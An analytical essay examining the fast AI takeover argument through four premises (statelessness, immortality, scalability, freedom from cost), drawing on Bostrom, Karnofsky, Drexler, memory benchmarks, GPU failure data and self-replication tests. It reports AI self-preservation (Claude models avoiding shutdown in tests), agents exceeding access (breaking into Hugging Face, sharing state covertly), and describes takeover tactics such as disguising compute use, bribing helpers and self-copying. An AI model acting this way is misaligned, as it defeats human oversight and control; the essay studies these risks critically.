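# The fast AI takeover scenario and four premises behind it: statelessness, immortality, scalability and freedom from cost

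## The fast takeover argument and its four premises

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over the world's important decisions and resources against human wishes, and humans cannot reverse it. A fast takeover would take days to months, too little time for people and institutions to respond. A slow one might take decades and involve no attack, as people hand decisions to machines one by one and lose the means of taking them back. This slow process is usually called gradual disempowerment.

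Machine revolts have been a staple of fiction since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* in 1920. The modern argument owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and it has since reached governments. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about human extinction to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026).

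Many accounts of a fast takeover combine four separate premises, treating the AI as software that has nothing to lose (statelessness), cannot die (immortality), can multiply at will (scalability) and costs nothing to run (freedom from cost).

An AI takeover need not cause human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that public debate tends to conflate. Human extinction means that no member of the species remains alive, so even a catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of it. Irreversible civilisational collapse leaves survivors who are unable to rebuild. Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive, perhaps numerous and prosperous, but with no meaningful influence over their civilisation's future and no realistic way to regain it. A takeover always disempowers people, whether or not it kills them. Someone who predicts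 extinction therefore has to explain what would reach the last scattered survivors, while someone who predicts takeover has to explain why several billion living people could not win back control.

### Weights, running copies and agents

A current AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Training is slow and expensive, but it produces a file of weights that anyone with access can copy exactly. The file does nothing until an operator loads the weights onto suitable chips and runs them, which engineers call inference. Each process that executes the weights is a running copy, and many copies can run at once, on one machine or across a hundred data centres.

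A chatbot that answers a question and stops has few ways of affecting anything. Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and running it in a loop in which the model picks a step, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model so it can pick the next one. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this autonomy as a matter of engineering and permissions that doesn't imply the system is conscious.

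As an agent works, it builds up state, meaning everything the running copy has that its weights do not contain. State includes the text in its context (what the model can take into account at one time), its notes and files, its accounts, and any unfinished job. Two copies of the same weights start out identical, but an hour later only one of them may have the password to a server.

### The argument in steps

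The fast takeover argument centres on Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or other means large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that such an advantage is relative to circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. An AI that destroyed civilisation and perished with it would have caused a catastrophe without ever having held the advantage.

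The argument then runs as follows.

1. Developers build AI agents whose aims conflict with human interests.
2. The agents equal or surpass people at the work that brings power: research, hacking, persuasion, planning. Where they merely equal people, numbers have to make up the difference, and scalability enters.
3. They turn this ability into a decisive strategic advantage before humans can catch up. Scalability does much of the work here, together with freedom from cost, since a lead that had to wait for money and hardware would give people time.
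4. They attempt a takeover, because they stand to gain more from the attempt than from continued obedience. Statelessness lowers the stakes, as a copy with nothing to lose has little reason for caution.
5. Human resistance fails and the AI systems stay in control. Immortality enters because people will try to switch the systems off. Freedom from cost returns because the machines have to keep running afterwards.

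None of the four premises addresses whether an AI's aims would conflict with human ones. People usually defend that step by arguing that goal-directed systems are worth money and that training may produce them even when nobody intends it. Grace (2022) sets out this defence in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* to look for weaknesses in it. The case does not depend on malice; Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject, worries less about AI built for aggression than about AI whose goals happen to be incompatible with human survival.

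*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a work on how the US government might detect and respond to such threats, describes a scenario that follows these steps. A company's leaders use ever stronger AI to speed up their AI research. The system earns their trust with one breakthrough after another, and it strikes only when it has enough resources and influence to be confident of overpowering humanity. Its agents research new weapons. They may also research robotics, nanomachines and chip manufacturing to rebuild the infrastructure the system would need after a takeover. The work concedes that how a real attempt would unfold is highly uncertain. Still, including chip manufacturing in the scenario contradicts the premise that AI runs free of cost.

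Much depends on how quickly one project pulls ahead. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even at 10,000 times it would have only a modest share of world output. He thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to plunder the world without serious repercussions. The exception he allowed was an abrupt change in which resources matter. If the capacity to do AI research suddenly came to account for most of what mattered, a company might go from having 0.01 per cent of the world's resources to having 90 per cent. Without such a rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

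In the same discussion, one participant offered Cortés and Pizarro as a historical test case, since each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that epidemics had caused many of the deaths and that large numbers of local rebels had joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo answered some years later that an AI would have human allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. This reply preserves the analogy, but it makes the AI's advantage depend partly on human allies who can withdraw their armies.

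The decision to attempt a takeover deserves more attention than it gets. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 and did not use it to rule the world. (It may not have been able to. A participant in the reading group pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from the loss of most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942.) According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom contends that many of the restraints on human powers in that position would not apply to an artificial system. People hesitate to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might not. This makes no difference if success is close to certain. Otherwise, the decision depends on what the AI would lose by failing, which in turn depends on statelessness and immortality.

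### Superior minds or superior numbers

Proponents disagree about where the lead comes from. In the older version of the argument, it comes from intelligence far beyond the human range. Bostrom attributes "cognitive superpowers" to such a system: it could improve its own design, break into software across the world, manipulate people, amass wealth, devise plans that nobody detects in time, and invent weapons that defeat any army and that it can build quickly and cheaply. The assumption that it can build them cheaply contains much of the fourth premise, freedom from cost.

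Yudkowsky also makes a version of the argument. Bareis and colleagues cite his published debate with the economist Robin Hanson for the view that advanced AI is held back more by the lack of a new idea than by hardware, and another of his texts for the view that clear evidence of its approach may appear only within two years of its arrival. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, groups a post of his with posts by Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky as arguments for a "hostile takeover" of the Earth's resources, and equates the situation they describe with Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. In Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing, the AI can typically win easily and in many ways. On that assumption, electricity seems like a detail, and so does the number of copies if a single system is clever enough. But the AI's plans must not run into any material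 obstacle that takes long to clear, so this version relies less on the number of copies and more on freedom from cost.

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes that systems with roughly human skills coordinate to do this, without asking why they would, and argues that they could succeed because there would be so many of them. The developer of the first such system could run several hundred million copies on the computing power that had trained it. The copies would earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, which would allow more copies to run. He compares them to a population of highly skilled humans, as large as ours and growing, trying to bring down civilisation from another planet using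 only the internet.

He then considers the objection that people could unplug the servers, and grants that this makes things harder for the AI systems. If their intentions became plain, humans could attack or shut down the few sites that hold most of the servers, so the systems would first need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run machines and build equipment. They might persuade, bribe or threaten people into renting it for them. They might also make a company's data centre appear to be doing the company's work. Until they had a headquarters, they would mostly behave and wait, like the future rebels in a civil war. If humans instead kept AI scarce, a single escaped system could break into a few servers, recruit a few helpers and multiply with little competition for computing power.

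### Each premise in a strong and a weak form

A premise can take a strong form, that a limit does not exist for AI, or a weak form, that the limit is much looser for AI than for people. The two are easy to confuse because the same sentence can often be read either way. This ambiguity is worth watching for in Bostrom's list of ten advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints from his book. Five of the advantages are in hardware and five are in software. One hardware advantage is raw speed, since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second.

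The term "statelessness" comes from software engineering. A stateless server remembers nothing between requests, so an operator can replace it without users noticing. The strong form of the premise is that running copies of an AI are interchangeable and nothing is lost when one is destroyed. The weak form is that losing a copy matters far less than a person's death, because the weights and saved records restore most of what the copy was. Bostrom comes close to the strong form when he describes a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs that share a goal and so avoid the quarrels of human groups. But he also imagines a billion copies that synchronise their databases periodically, so that each knows whatever any other learned in the previous hour. Those copies diverge between exchanges, and if one stops before the next exchange, whatever it learned since the last one is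 lost.

The strong form of the immortality premise is that no shutdown or failure is final. Bostrom's list supports a narrower claim about wear: brains tire within hours and decay within decades, while microprocessors do neither. Most writers are more concerned with whether people can control the machine. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021), on the safety of artificial superintelligence (ASI), states that "immortal" need not be literal, because a system is dangerous enough if people have no method of stopping or destroying it. That is a weak form of the premise, and Karnofsky's is weaker still, because people can switch off his AI systems at first and the systems have to escape that control.

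Scalability in the strong form means that both numbers and power can grow without practical limit. In the weak form, copies multiply much faster than people can raise and train successors, up to some ceiling. For Bostrom, that ceiling depends on hardware. Software can quickly produce copies "to fill the available hardware base", and hardware can grow up to "very high physical limits". Karnofsky's argument needs only a population on the scale of humanity's. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues from the scaling properties of digital software that a takeover would tend to centralise decision-making. There the premise affects what the world would look like after a takeover as well as how a takeover might happen. Showing that the number of copies can grow does not establish that their power would grow too.

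Freedom from cost is not among Bostrom's ten advantages, although several of them would be of little use without it. In its strong form, the premise is that growth and action cost nothing. In its weak form, they have costs, but these are small compared with the gains or are borne by someone else. An economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) shows that the argument may need very little of this freedom. Let *s* be an agent's power and *c*(*s*) the resources it must spend to reach that power, where the cost never falls as power rises and its rate of increase never slows. An AI with power *s* can take everything that weaker agents hold. If each further unit of power always brings in more resources than it costs, the AI keeps gaining power until it is the strongest agent. But it starts at *s* = 0 and must take resources from weak agents before it can gain the power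 to take them from strong ones. It therefore needs *c*(0) = 0, meaning that its first resources must be free. The paper observes that philosophers usually fill this gap with persuasion or trade.

Karnofsky also describes AI systems that earn money and rent servers. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* recommends quotas on computation and storage as a preventive measure, on the grounds that people once misused air and water because they seemed free. Such quotas would make little sense if computation and storage were unlimited.

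Neither Bostrom's list nor Karnofsky's post presents the four premises as premises, which is typical of writing on the subject. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024 for work on existential risk from AI and read the 81 peer-reviewed papers that passed their screening. Almost none discussed the material, institutional or economic conditions of the futures they described, and most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that resource constraints and the laws of physics eventually limit any path to better AI. An earlier critic, writing on technology writer Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, identified five unstated assumptions in the takeover scenario and judged that no evidence supported any of them.

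The finding of Bareis and colleagues calls for some caution because they are open critics of the field and their method leaves out the books and blog posts where, as they acknowledge, most of the debate takes place. Also, a paper that never mentions electricity has not claimed that AI can do without it, and its author, if pressed, would probably retreat at once to a weak form of the premise.

The retreat is reasonable, but it introduces delays that a fast takeover has no time for. An AI that can fill all available hardware still has to get the hardware. One that can pay its way must first earn the money, and one that people cannot switch off once it has a safe base must first find the base. Karnofsky's scenario allows for such delays, since his AI systems spend a long while behaving well and gathering strength. The final blow in his account could come within days, but the preparation would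 take longer, and people would still have a chance to notice during that time.

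## Statelessness: what a running AI carries and can lose

The strong form of statelessness is nearly true of a language model answering a single question, but it becomes less true the longer an agent works.

### From request to reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When a request arrives, software converts it into tokens and passes them through the model's layers, where the weights transform them into a list of probabilities, one for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. This process does not change the weights, so the model retains nothing afterward.

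A chatbot can refer to what a user wrote ten minutes ago because software outside the model saves the conversation and sends all of it in again with each new message. The next message may well go to a different machine, or to a different model, since the record is ordinary text, and the user might never notice.

Developers could in principle let a model keep learning from its users, but learning means changing the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the changes that store something new overwrite what the weights held before. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and still see it in large language models. The brain seems to avoid it by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in groups of neurons that barely overlap, while the neocortex adjusts slowly. Language models have no equivalent of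 the hippocampus, so developers train them in big batches before release, and telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights.

Fixed weights also have commercial appeal. Gabe Goodhart, a chief architect at IBM, argues in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that they build trust, because a system that worked yesterday should work today.

### What an agent adds, and how large it is

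Suppose a company sets an agent to move its customer records to a new database over three weeks. The agent keeps notes on what it has tried, writes scripts, holds passwords for both systems, and at any moment has moved only some of the records. None of this is in the model's weights. If the machine fails, a fresh copy of the model can read the saved notes and carry on, but it will lack whatever the old copy had worked out since its last save. A backup also preserves the passwords, but whoever runs a system can close the agent's account, which makes the password useless. Restoring the agent's files doesn't return the half-moved database to its earlier state either.

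All this data is usually small compared with the model. At one byte per weight, a model with 1.05 trillion weights occupies about 1.05 terabytes. A link of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, so copying the whole model takes 14 minutes if nothing else slows it down.

While a copy runs, it also holds a key-value cache. For every token in the context, each layer calculates two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which the model consults when it processes later tokens. The software saves them so that it does not have to recalculate them in every round. The size of the cache in bytes is

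2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values. A key-value head is one of several parallel units in a layer, and the head dimension is the length of the key or value that each unit stores for a token. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 327,680 bytes for each token. A context of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, needs roughly 33 gigabytes.

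As plain text, the same 100,000 tokens take up less than one megabyte. If the machine loses power, the cache disappears, but any copy of the model can rebuild it by processing the text again, which takes some computation and a little time. An agent that saves its text as it goes therefore loses very little of its own data in a crash. The strong form of the premise is nearly right about that data, but most of what the agent can lose permanently is on other people's systems.

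### Replaceable, or able to follow a plan

A copy that started every session blank could not take part in the long wait that Karnofsky describes. Identical copies might each conclude that they should wait for a better moment, since the same weights in the same situation tend to produce the same answer. But unless an earlier copy left a record, later copies would not know which server it had rented under a false name or what it had promised the man who signed the lease.

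The record is then a liability because people can delete it, seize it or read it. A plan in plain language is also far better evidence than the weights, which nobody can read like a document. A stateless AI is easy to replace but cannot follow a plot that takes months. To do that, an AI has to keep state, which it can then lose.

The standard way to soften this trade-off is to store data separately from the programs that use it. Large internet services keep users' data in databases apart from their stateless servers, so that any server can pick up any job. An AI could store its plans the same way and would then lose almost nothing when a single copy ended, but the store would become the weak point. Extra backups would reduce the risk of losing the store but raise the risk of discovery. Encryption would hide the contents, but every new copy would need the key, which must also be kept somewhere.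 Agents can also share state among themselves, as OpenAI's agents did on an unsanctioned message board when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but investigators can read a message board afterwards.

The step from "nothing to lose" to "little reason for caution" is also doubtful. If a copy's aims end with its task, it neither loses from a failed takeover nor gains from a successful one. If its aims concern the wider world, it has a reason to want the takeover to succeed whatever happens to the copy itself, and therefore a reason to avoid a clumsy attempt. If it were caught, the developer might withdraw or retrain the model, which would remove every other copy with the same aims.

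### Stateless services as a safety design

In the takeover argument, statelessness is an advantage for the machine, but *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) presents it as a way to keep powerful AI manageable. Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services, replaces the single superintelligent agent with many systems that each perform a task on request. Together, these systems could do anything a superintelligence could, including developing new AI services, without any lasting agent at the centre.

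Drexler thinks people model AI too closely on animals. An organism has to exist continuously and look after itself, and it learns from its own experience. Software doesn't have to run continuously. An operator can start an instance when there is work, stop it afterwards, and download a file to create the next one. By default, computational systems also don't accumulate changes of state or pursue outcomes beyond the immediate task. Drexler's example is a machine translation system, which has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating and would still have none if it were far more intelligent. Gathering power or resisting shutdown would be wasted effort for a task limited in scope and time, and Drexler expects that developers who optimise such systems for efficiency will tend to remove that behaviour.

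Drexler also argues that statelessness can help prevent collusion. One proposal for controlling superintelligent systems is to have them check one another's answers, and the usual objection is that they would conspire. Drexler replies that conspiracies need favourable conditions, such as a small number of participants with similar histories and objectives who deal with each other repeatedly and can observe what the others do. Designers can avoid these conditions by using many different systems, some to propose answers and others to find fault with them, and giving each only the information its task requires. A single critic that refuses to go along may be enough to expose a deception. Designers can also apply the same fixed instance to problem after problem with no memory of the earlier ones, so that it cannot return a favour or punish a betrayal.

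Software engineering gives another reason for the design. Engineers avoid letting state build up in services that must not fail, because a service's behaviour would then depend on its whole history, which no test can cover. A fixed model that starts each session from a known input is much easier to test. It also has no running total of money earned or users satisfied that it could increase by changing the world outside the session.

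However, people want assistants that remember them and agents that can finish long jobs, so developers have good reasons to add state. Drexler accepts that one could build a unitary agent out of services, and that dangerous agents might emerge from services without anyone intending it. He argues that general capability does not require such agents, which could be true even if companies build them anyway.

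Another reply is that an AI without memory can still have a consistent influence. Imagine a chatbot with human-level judgement and no memory, which its developer and many other organisations consult for ten years. If training has left the chatbot convinced that it is good for people, it might advise each of them to rely on it a little more and give it more computing power. No session has a record of any other, but the advice always leans the same way because it comes from the same weights. After ten years, the chatbot or its successor could be in a very strong position. Defenders of stateless design answer that the power in this example belongs to the people who follow the advice, and that using models with different training would make the advice less uniform. The danger seems real to me only on a slow timescale, because a process that needs ten years of willing customers resembles gradual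 disempowerment more than fast takeover.

### How well agents use their memory

AI agents can answer far more questions about an unfamiliar workplace when they have records of past work there. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collected records of AI agents working on customised websites, such as an online shop and an office service desk, and posed 451 questions that an experienced colleague there could answer. Some concern the layout of a page, others the recurring faults that newcomers don't expect. Without the records, the best frontier model tested answered 14.1 per cent correctly. With up to 500 past task records, a conventional retrieval system, which searches for relevant passages and puts them into the context, reached 48.5 per cent. The best result, 72.5 per cent, came from storing the records as ordinary files and letting a coding agent search them.

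The gap between 14.1 and 72.5 per cent somewhat overstates the value of memory, because Wu and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of four strong models had failed without the records, and the two figures come from slightly different sets of questions. Still, a copy that lost those files would lose most of its competence on that site. It could not have kept them in its context instead, because the longest histories run to about 115 million tokens. With the example model above, a cache of that length would take up nearly 38 terabytes, 36 times as much as the weights of the trillion-parameter model.

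A longer context can even make answers worse. When Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, it got 65.3 per cent of answers right with the complete records that contained them, and 86.3 per cent with short excerpts around the evidence and summary notes. Selecting the right material also takes time. An off-the-shelf coding agent needed about three minutes per question.

Answering questions about the past is easier than acting on it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) draws this distinction and judges agents by the state in which they leave a simulated world, including whether they acted on the latest value of a fact that had changed. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether agents can act on past information, using 701 tasks, each divided into sessions that depend on earlier ones. For instance, an agent that bought a television in one session must later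 choose a stand that fits it. The tasks average about seven sessions and 57 steps. The study compared agents that kept the whole history in context with agents that used retrieval or a dedicated memory system, and the best of them completed about 20 per cent of tasks on average.

In the shopping tasks, the agents got 52 per cent of the individual purchases right on average but completed only 2 per cent of the full sets. None of the 13 set-ups completed a group travel plan, where each new traveller's wishes refer to those of earlier ones. Success fell as the chain of sessions grew longer. He and colleagues attribute this partly to small errors in the agent's picture of the task that build up from session to session. Separate memory systems helped in long web searches, where the history was longer than the model could use, but in other tasks they often did no better than the plain history.

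Most of these set-ups ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, so the scores don't show what stronger models can do. The same is true of *Harness the Memory* (2026), which ran the travel tasks on a model with eight billion parameters and found that every type of memory scored between 2.6 and 4.0 per cent, even with partial credit. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is better evidence about frontier models. More than 50 specialists built its tasks from professional work. Each task has five levels that an agent must pass in order, and the later levels draw on experience from the earlier ones. The best of 17 combinations of frontier models and supporting software passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and finished all five in 23.3 per cent of tasks. Feedback after a failure and one chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

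A covert takeover plan would be a much longer chain of dependent sessions, and nobody would supply the feedback. If an agent got each stage right 95 per cent of the time and could not repair its mistakes, it would complete all of a plan's 20 stages only about 36 per cent of the time. This is a reason to doubt that the agents of 2026 could carry out such a plan, but a weaker reason to doubt that their successors could, given how fast agents' time horizons have grown.

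### Learning after deployment

An AI could retain more of what it learns by making better use of notes or by having its weights changed during use. Opinions differ on how hard the second will be. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel regards the lack of continual learning as a huge obstacle that will take more than a few years to remove, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that the problem is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

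To reduce forgetting, researchers have tried replaying old training data alongside the new, restricting changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills, and adding capacity for new skills. Google's Nested Learning lets different parts of a network change at different speeds, so that fast parts follow the immediate context while deep layers stay mostly fixed. According to IBM, Google's prototype, Hope, beat a standard model of the same general kind on tests of language and common-sense reasoning, but Goodhart does not think the results solve the problem of forgetting. Updating the context and the weights together may work best. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares the two methods and finds that further training can improve how an agent uses the experience it has stored.

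Success here would undermine the strong form of statelessness. If every copy changed its own weights as it worked, the original file would no longer be enough to restore a copy, and a full backup could grow from a few megabytes of text to a terabyte. Developers could shrink the backup by storing only a compact set of changes, but they would still need a separate set for each copy. Goodhart points out that such a model could behave differently for different users, which is a problem for the company selling it and for any plan that relies on the copies behaving alike.

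### Whether copies keep the same aims

Even with fixed weights, copies of a model may develop different objectives. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) traces an AI's objectives to its training, its instructions and its memories. Copies of one model share the training, but their instructions and memories can differ from the start. In a hypothetical case set in 2030, a household assistant creates 17 copies of itself to improve an internet connection, and they work with models from other companies. Three months later federal agents arrive, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and none of the rest accepts responsibility. The assistant and its copies might count as one AI or as 18.

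Arbel and colleagues, who are lawyers and a philosopher, ask whom the law should hold to account for an AI's actions. Their term "thin identity" means connecting each action to a responsible human. "Thick identity" means picking out AI actors that last over time and have coherent goals, because a penalty deters only if it falls on the actor that misbehaved. These actors don't always correspond to a single model or a single running copy, since copies may share all, some or none of their goals.

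Their remedy is a company that humans own and AIs run, with its own money and computing power. The AIs in charge would have to be careful which other AIs they let in, because one with different goals could use the company's resources for its own projects. Arbel and colleagues expect them to audit their subordinates and test the alignment of every new agent, including those they create. Companies that neglected this would run out of resources and disappear.

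AIs planning a takeover would face the same problem without courts or contracts to help them. Bostrom's copy clan avoids it by assumption. Copies with the same weights are more likely than people to share a goal, and different memories may change a copy's beliefs more often than its goals. But two copies with the same goal can still disagree about whether it is time to act. Drexler adds that people facing a group of agents can deal with one of them or with its rival, and that treating the group as a single agent leaves out this choice. A copy that had become loyal to its user over months of work could report the others, and it could hand over the whole plan because it would have the shared record that allowed them to cooperate.

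## Immortality: stored weights, failing hardware and self-copying

The immortality premise starts from the fact that software can outlast the computer it runs on. Geoffrey Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), calls this "immortal" computation. Manufacturers make digital chips so precisely that exactly the same model can run on different machines, and the model survives the loss of any one of them. This precision requires expensive fabrication and a lot of electricity.

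Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, contrasts this with "mortal" computation, in which a machine learns to exploit the quirks of its own components. Such analogue hardware could run on very little power, as brains do, but what it learned would be useless on any other machine and would be lost when the hardware failed. An old machine could teach a new one only by producing outputs for it to imitate, which Hinton calls slow and painful. Digital copies can instead study thousands of datasets at once and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. Hinton thinks people would be unlikely to stop a digital superintelligence if it ever wanted control, so the urgent task is to ensure that it never wants to.

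*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) objects that immortal computations have never existed, because software is just a configuration of hardware. This is physically correct. A model exists as a pattern on some disk or memory chip, and survives only while at least one copy stays intact. But Hinton's distinction requires only that the same pattern can be set up elsewhere. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that general intelligence may require inseparable hardware and software. If so, the most capable AI would have no file to back up or send to a rented server. That remains a conjecture, and today's large language models are all immortal in Hinton's sense.

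### What survives and what ends it

Someone who calls an AI immortal may mean that its weights survive, that a running copy does, or that a plan does.

A model's weights last as long as one readable copy of the file exists. A fire or a failed disk destroys them only if nobody stored a copy elsewhere, and anyone who wants to delete them has to delete every copy. Once a developer has published the weights, deleting them is practically impossible, since anyone may have downloaded them.

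A running copy is much easier to end. It stops at once if the power fails, a chip it needs breaks, or the operator shuts it down. Deleting the weights file may not stop it, because the copy has already loaded the weights into its chips' memory and can keep running until the next restart.

A plan in progress depends on saved state, such as notes and accounts. The plan can outlast the copy that made it, but it can also fail while the weights and every running copy are intact, for instance if a bank freezes an account.

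Developers regularly shut down large numbers of running copies when they retire old models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company does this to free capacity for new models, and The Decoder adds that operating costs rise roughly in line with the number of models offered. A distributor can also end access to a model independently of its developer. GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot, its programming assistant, would drop GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 17 February 2026.

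A model's weights can survive its retirement. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, dates this promise to 4 November, two months before the first full retirement under the new process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes that retirement, which took place on 5 January 2026. As part of the process, staff interview the model about its own retirement. Opus 3 stayed available to some extent afterwards, but The Decoder reports no similar commitment for later models.

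Safety was one motive for these promises. According to The Decoder, some Claude models had acted to avoid a shutdown in alignment tests, and a model that expects its developer to keep its weights may have less reason to resist. This can only work on a model that cares about its own continuation. A model whose goal is a particular result in the world can't pursue it while archived, so the promise gives it little reason to cooperate. A thief, or a later AI with the right access, could also run the archived weights.

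### How often the hardware fails

Hardware failures end running copies of a model without anyone deciding to stop them. The best public figures come from training, which uses thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, for weeks at a time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times, and 419 of those stops were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, including 148 faulty GPUs and 72 failures of GPU memory.

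The rate for a single GPU is still low. Running 16,384 GPUs for 54 days amounts to about 2,420 GPU-years, so there was one unexpected interruption for every 5.8 GPU-years. The whole cluster stopped so often because its GPUs train in step. All of them must finish one round before any can start the next, so a single failure can halt the job.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give newer figures from Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. They put the rate for 100,000 GPUs at one failure every 18 minutes. A restart takes up to ten minutes, which would leave only 44 per cent of the time for training. They therefore divide the GPUs into groups that each train a replica of the model, so that only the group with the fault has to stop. This raised the productive share to 80 per cent.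 *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a lower estimate of one failure about every 30 minutes on a cluster of the same size.

For comparison, the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives older figures for OPT and BLOOM, two early large models, and *TrainMover* (2024) gives one for another job at Meta. The last column is calculated from the reported rates.

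| Job | GPUs | Reported rate | GPU-years per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, Meta | 992 | Over 40 interruptions in two weeks | Under 1 |
| BLOOM | 384 | One or two GPU failures a week | 3.7 to 7.4 |
| Another job at Meta | 1,024 | One failure every 7.9 hours | 0.9 |
| Llama 3, Meta | 16,384 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 5.8 |
| Recurring job, Meta | About 32,000 | 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers | About 9.5, at eight GPUs per server |
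| Estimate, Meta | 100,000 | One failure every 18 minutes | 3.4 |

The results differ tenfold, partly because some studies count failed GPUs and others count every interruption of a job. Meta's two newest figures are also hard to reconcile. At the rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes. The part most likely to fail varies too. Memory caused the most interruptions in the job that Salpekar and colleagues describe. But *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) found that on Delta, a research computer with 1,168 GPUs, memory ran over 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware.

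None of these numbers measures the working life of a chip, because many servers return to service after a reboot. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a closer measure from IBM, where hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month and many of the failures needed a repair by the vendor. At that rate, a machine would work for 20 to 50 months on average before it broke down.

The more GPUs an AI runs on, the more often hardware failures will interrupt it. A model with 1.05 trillion weights of one byte each needs at least 14 80-gigabyte GPUs. At Llama 3's rate, those 14 would run for about five months between interruptions, and a small model on a single GPU could run for years. A fast takeover would be over by then, and other copies could cover for any that failed. Hardware failure is therefore a weak objection to a fast takeover if the AI only has to keep running. If it also has to train a stronger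 successor, it needs a large cluster, which would be interrupted every few hours.

Automation handled most of this for Llama 3, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times in 54 days. Software can move a job off a broken server, but someone still has to repair or replace the server.

Some faults are harder to deal with because the hardware produces wrong numbers without an error message, which is called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that this happens every week or two while its Gemini models are in training. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days.

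A stored file is fairly safe from this kind of damage, because a checksum (a short number calculated from the whole file) reveals almost any change, and a clean copy can replace the damaged one. An AI running on stolen machines would have no engineers to track down a faulty server. It might be able to do this itself, but a copy whose own calculations have gone wrong would have trouble noticing the errors.

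### Tests of self-replication

A model that could not count on its developer to preserve it might try to survive by copying itself to machines outside the developer's control. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, has 20 families of tasks covering four parts of this process: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, starting a copy there, and keeping access to the machine. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. They are simplified versions of the real actions and take place in controlled environments.

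*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises an early result in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of 20 task families. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded.

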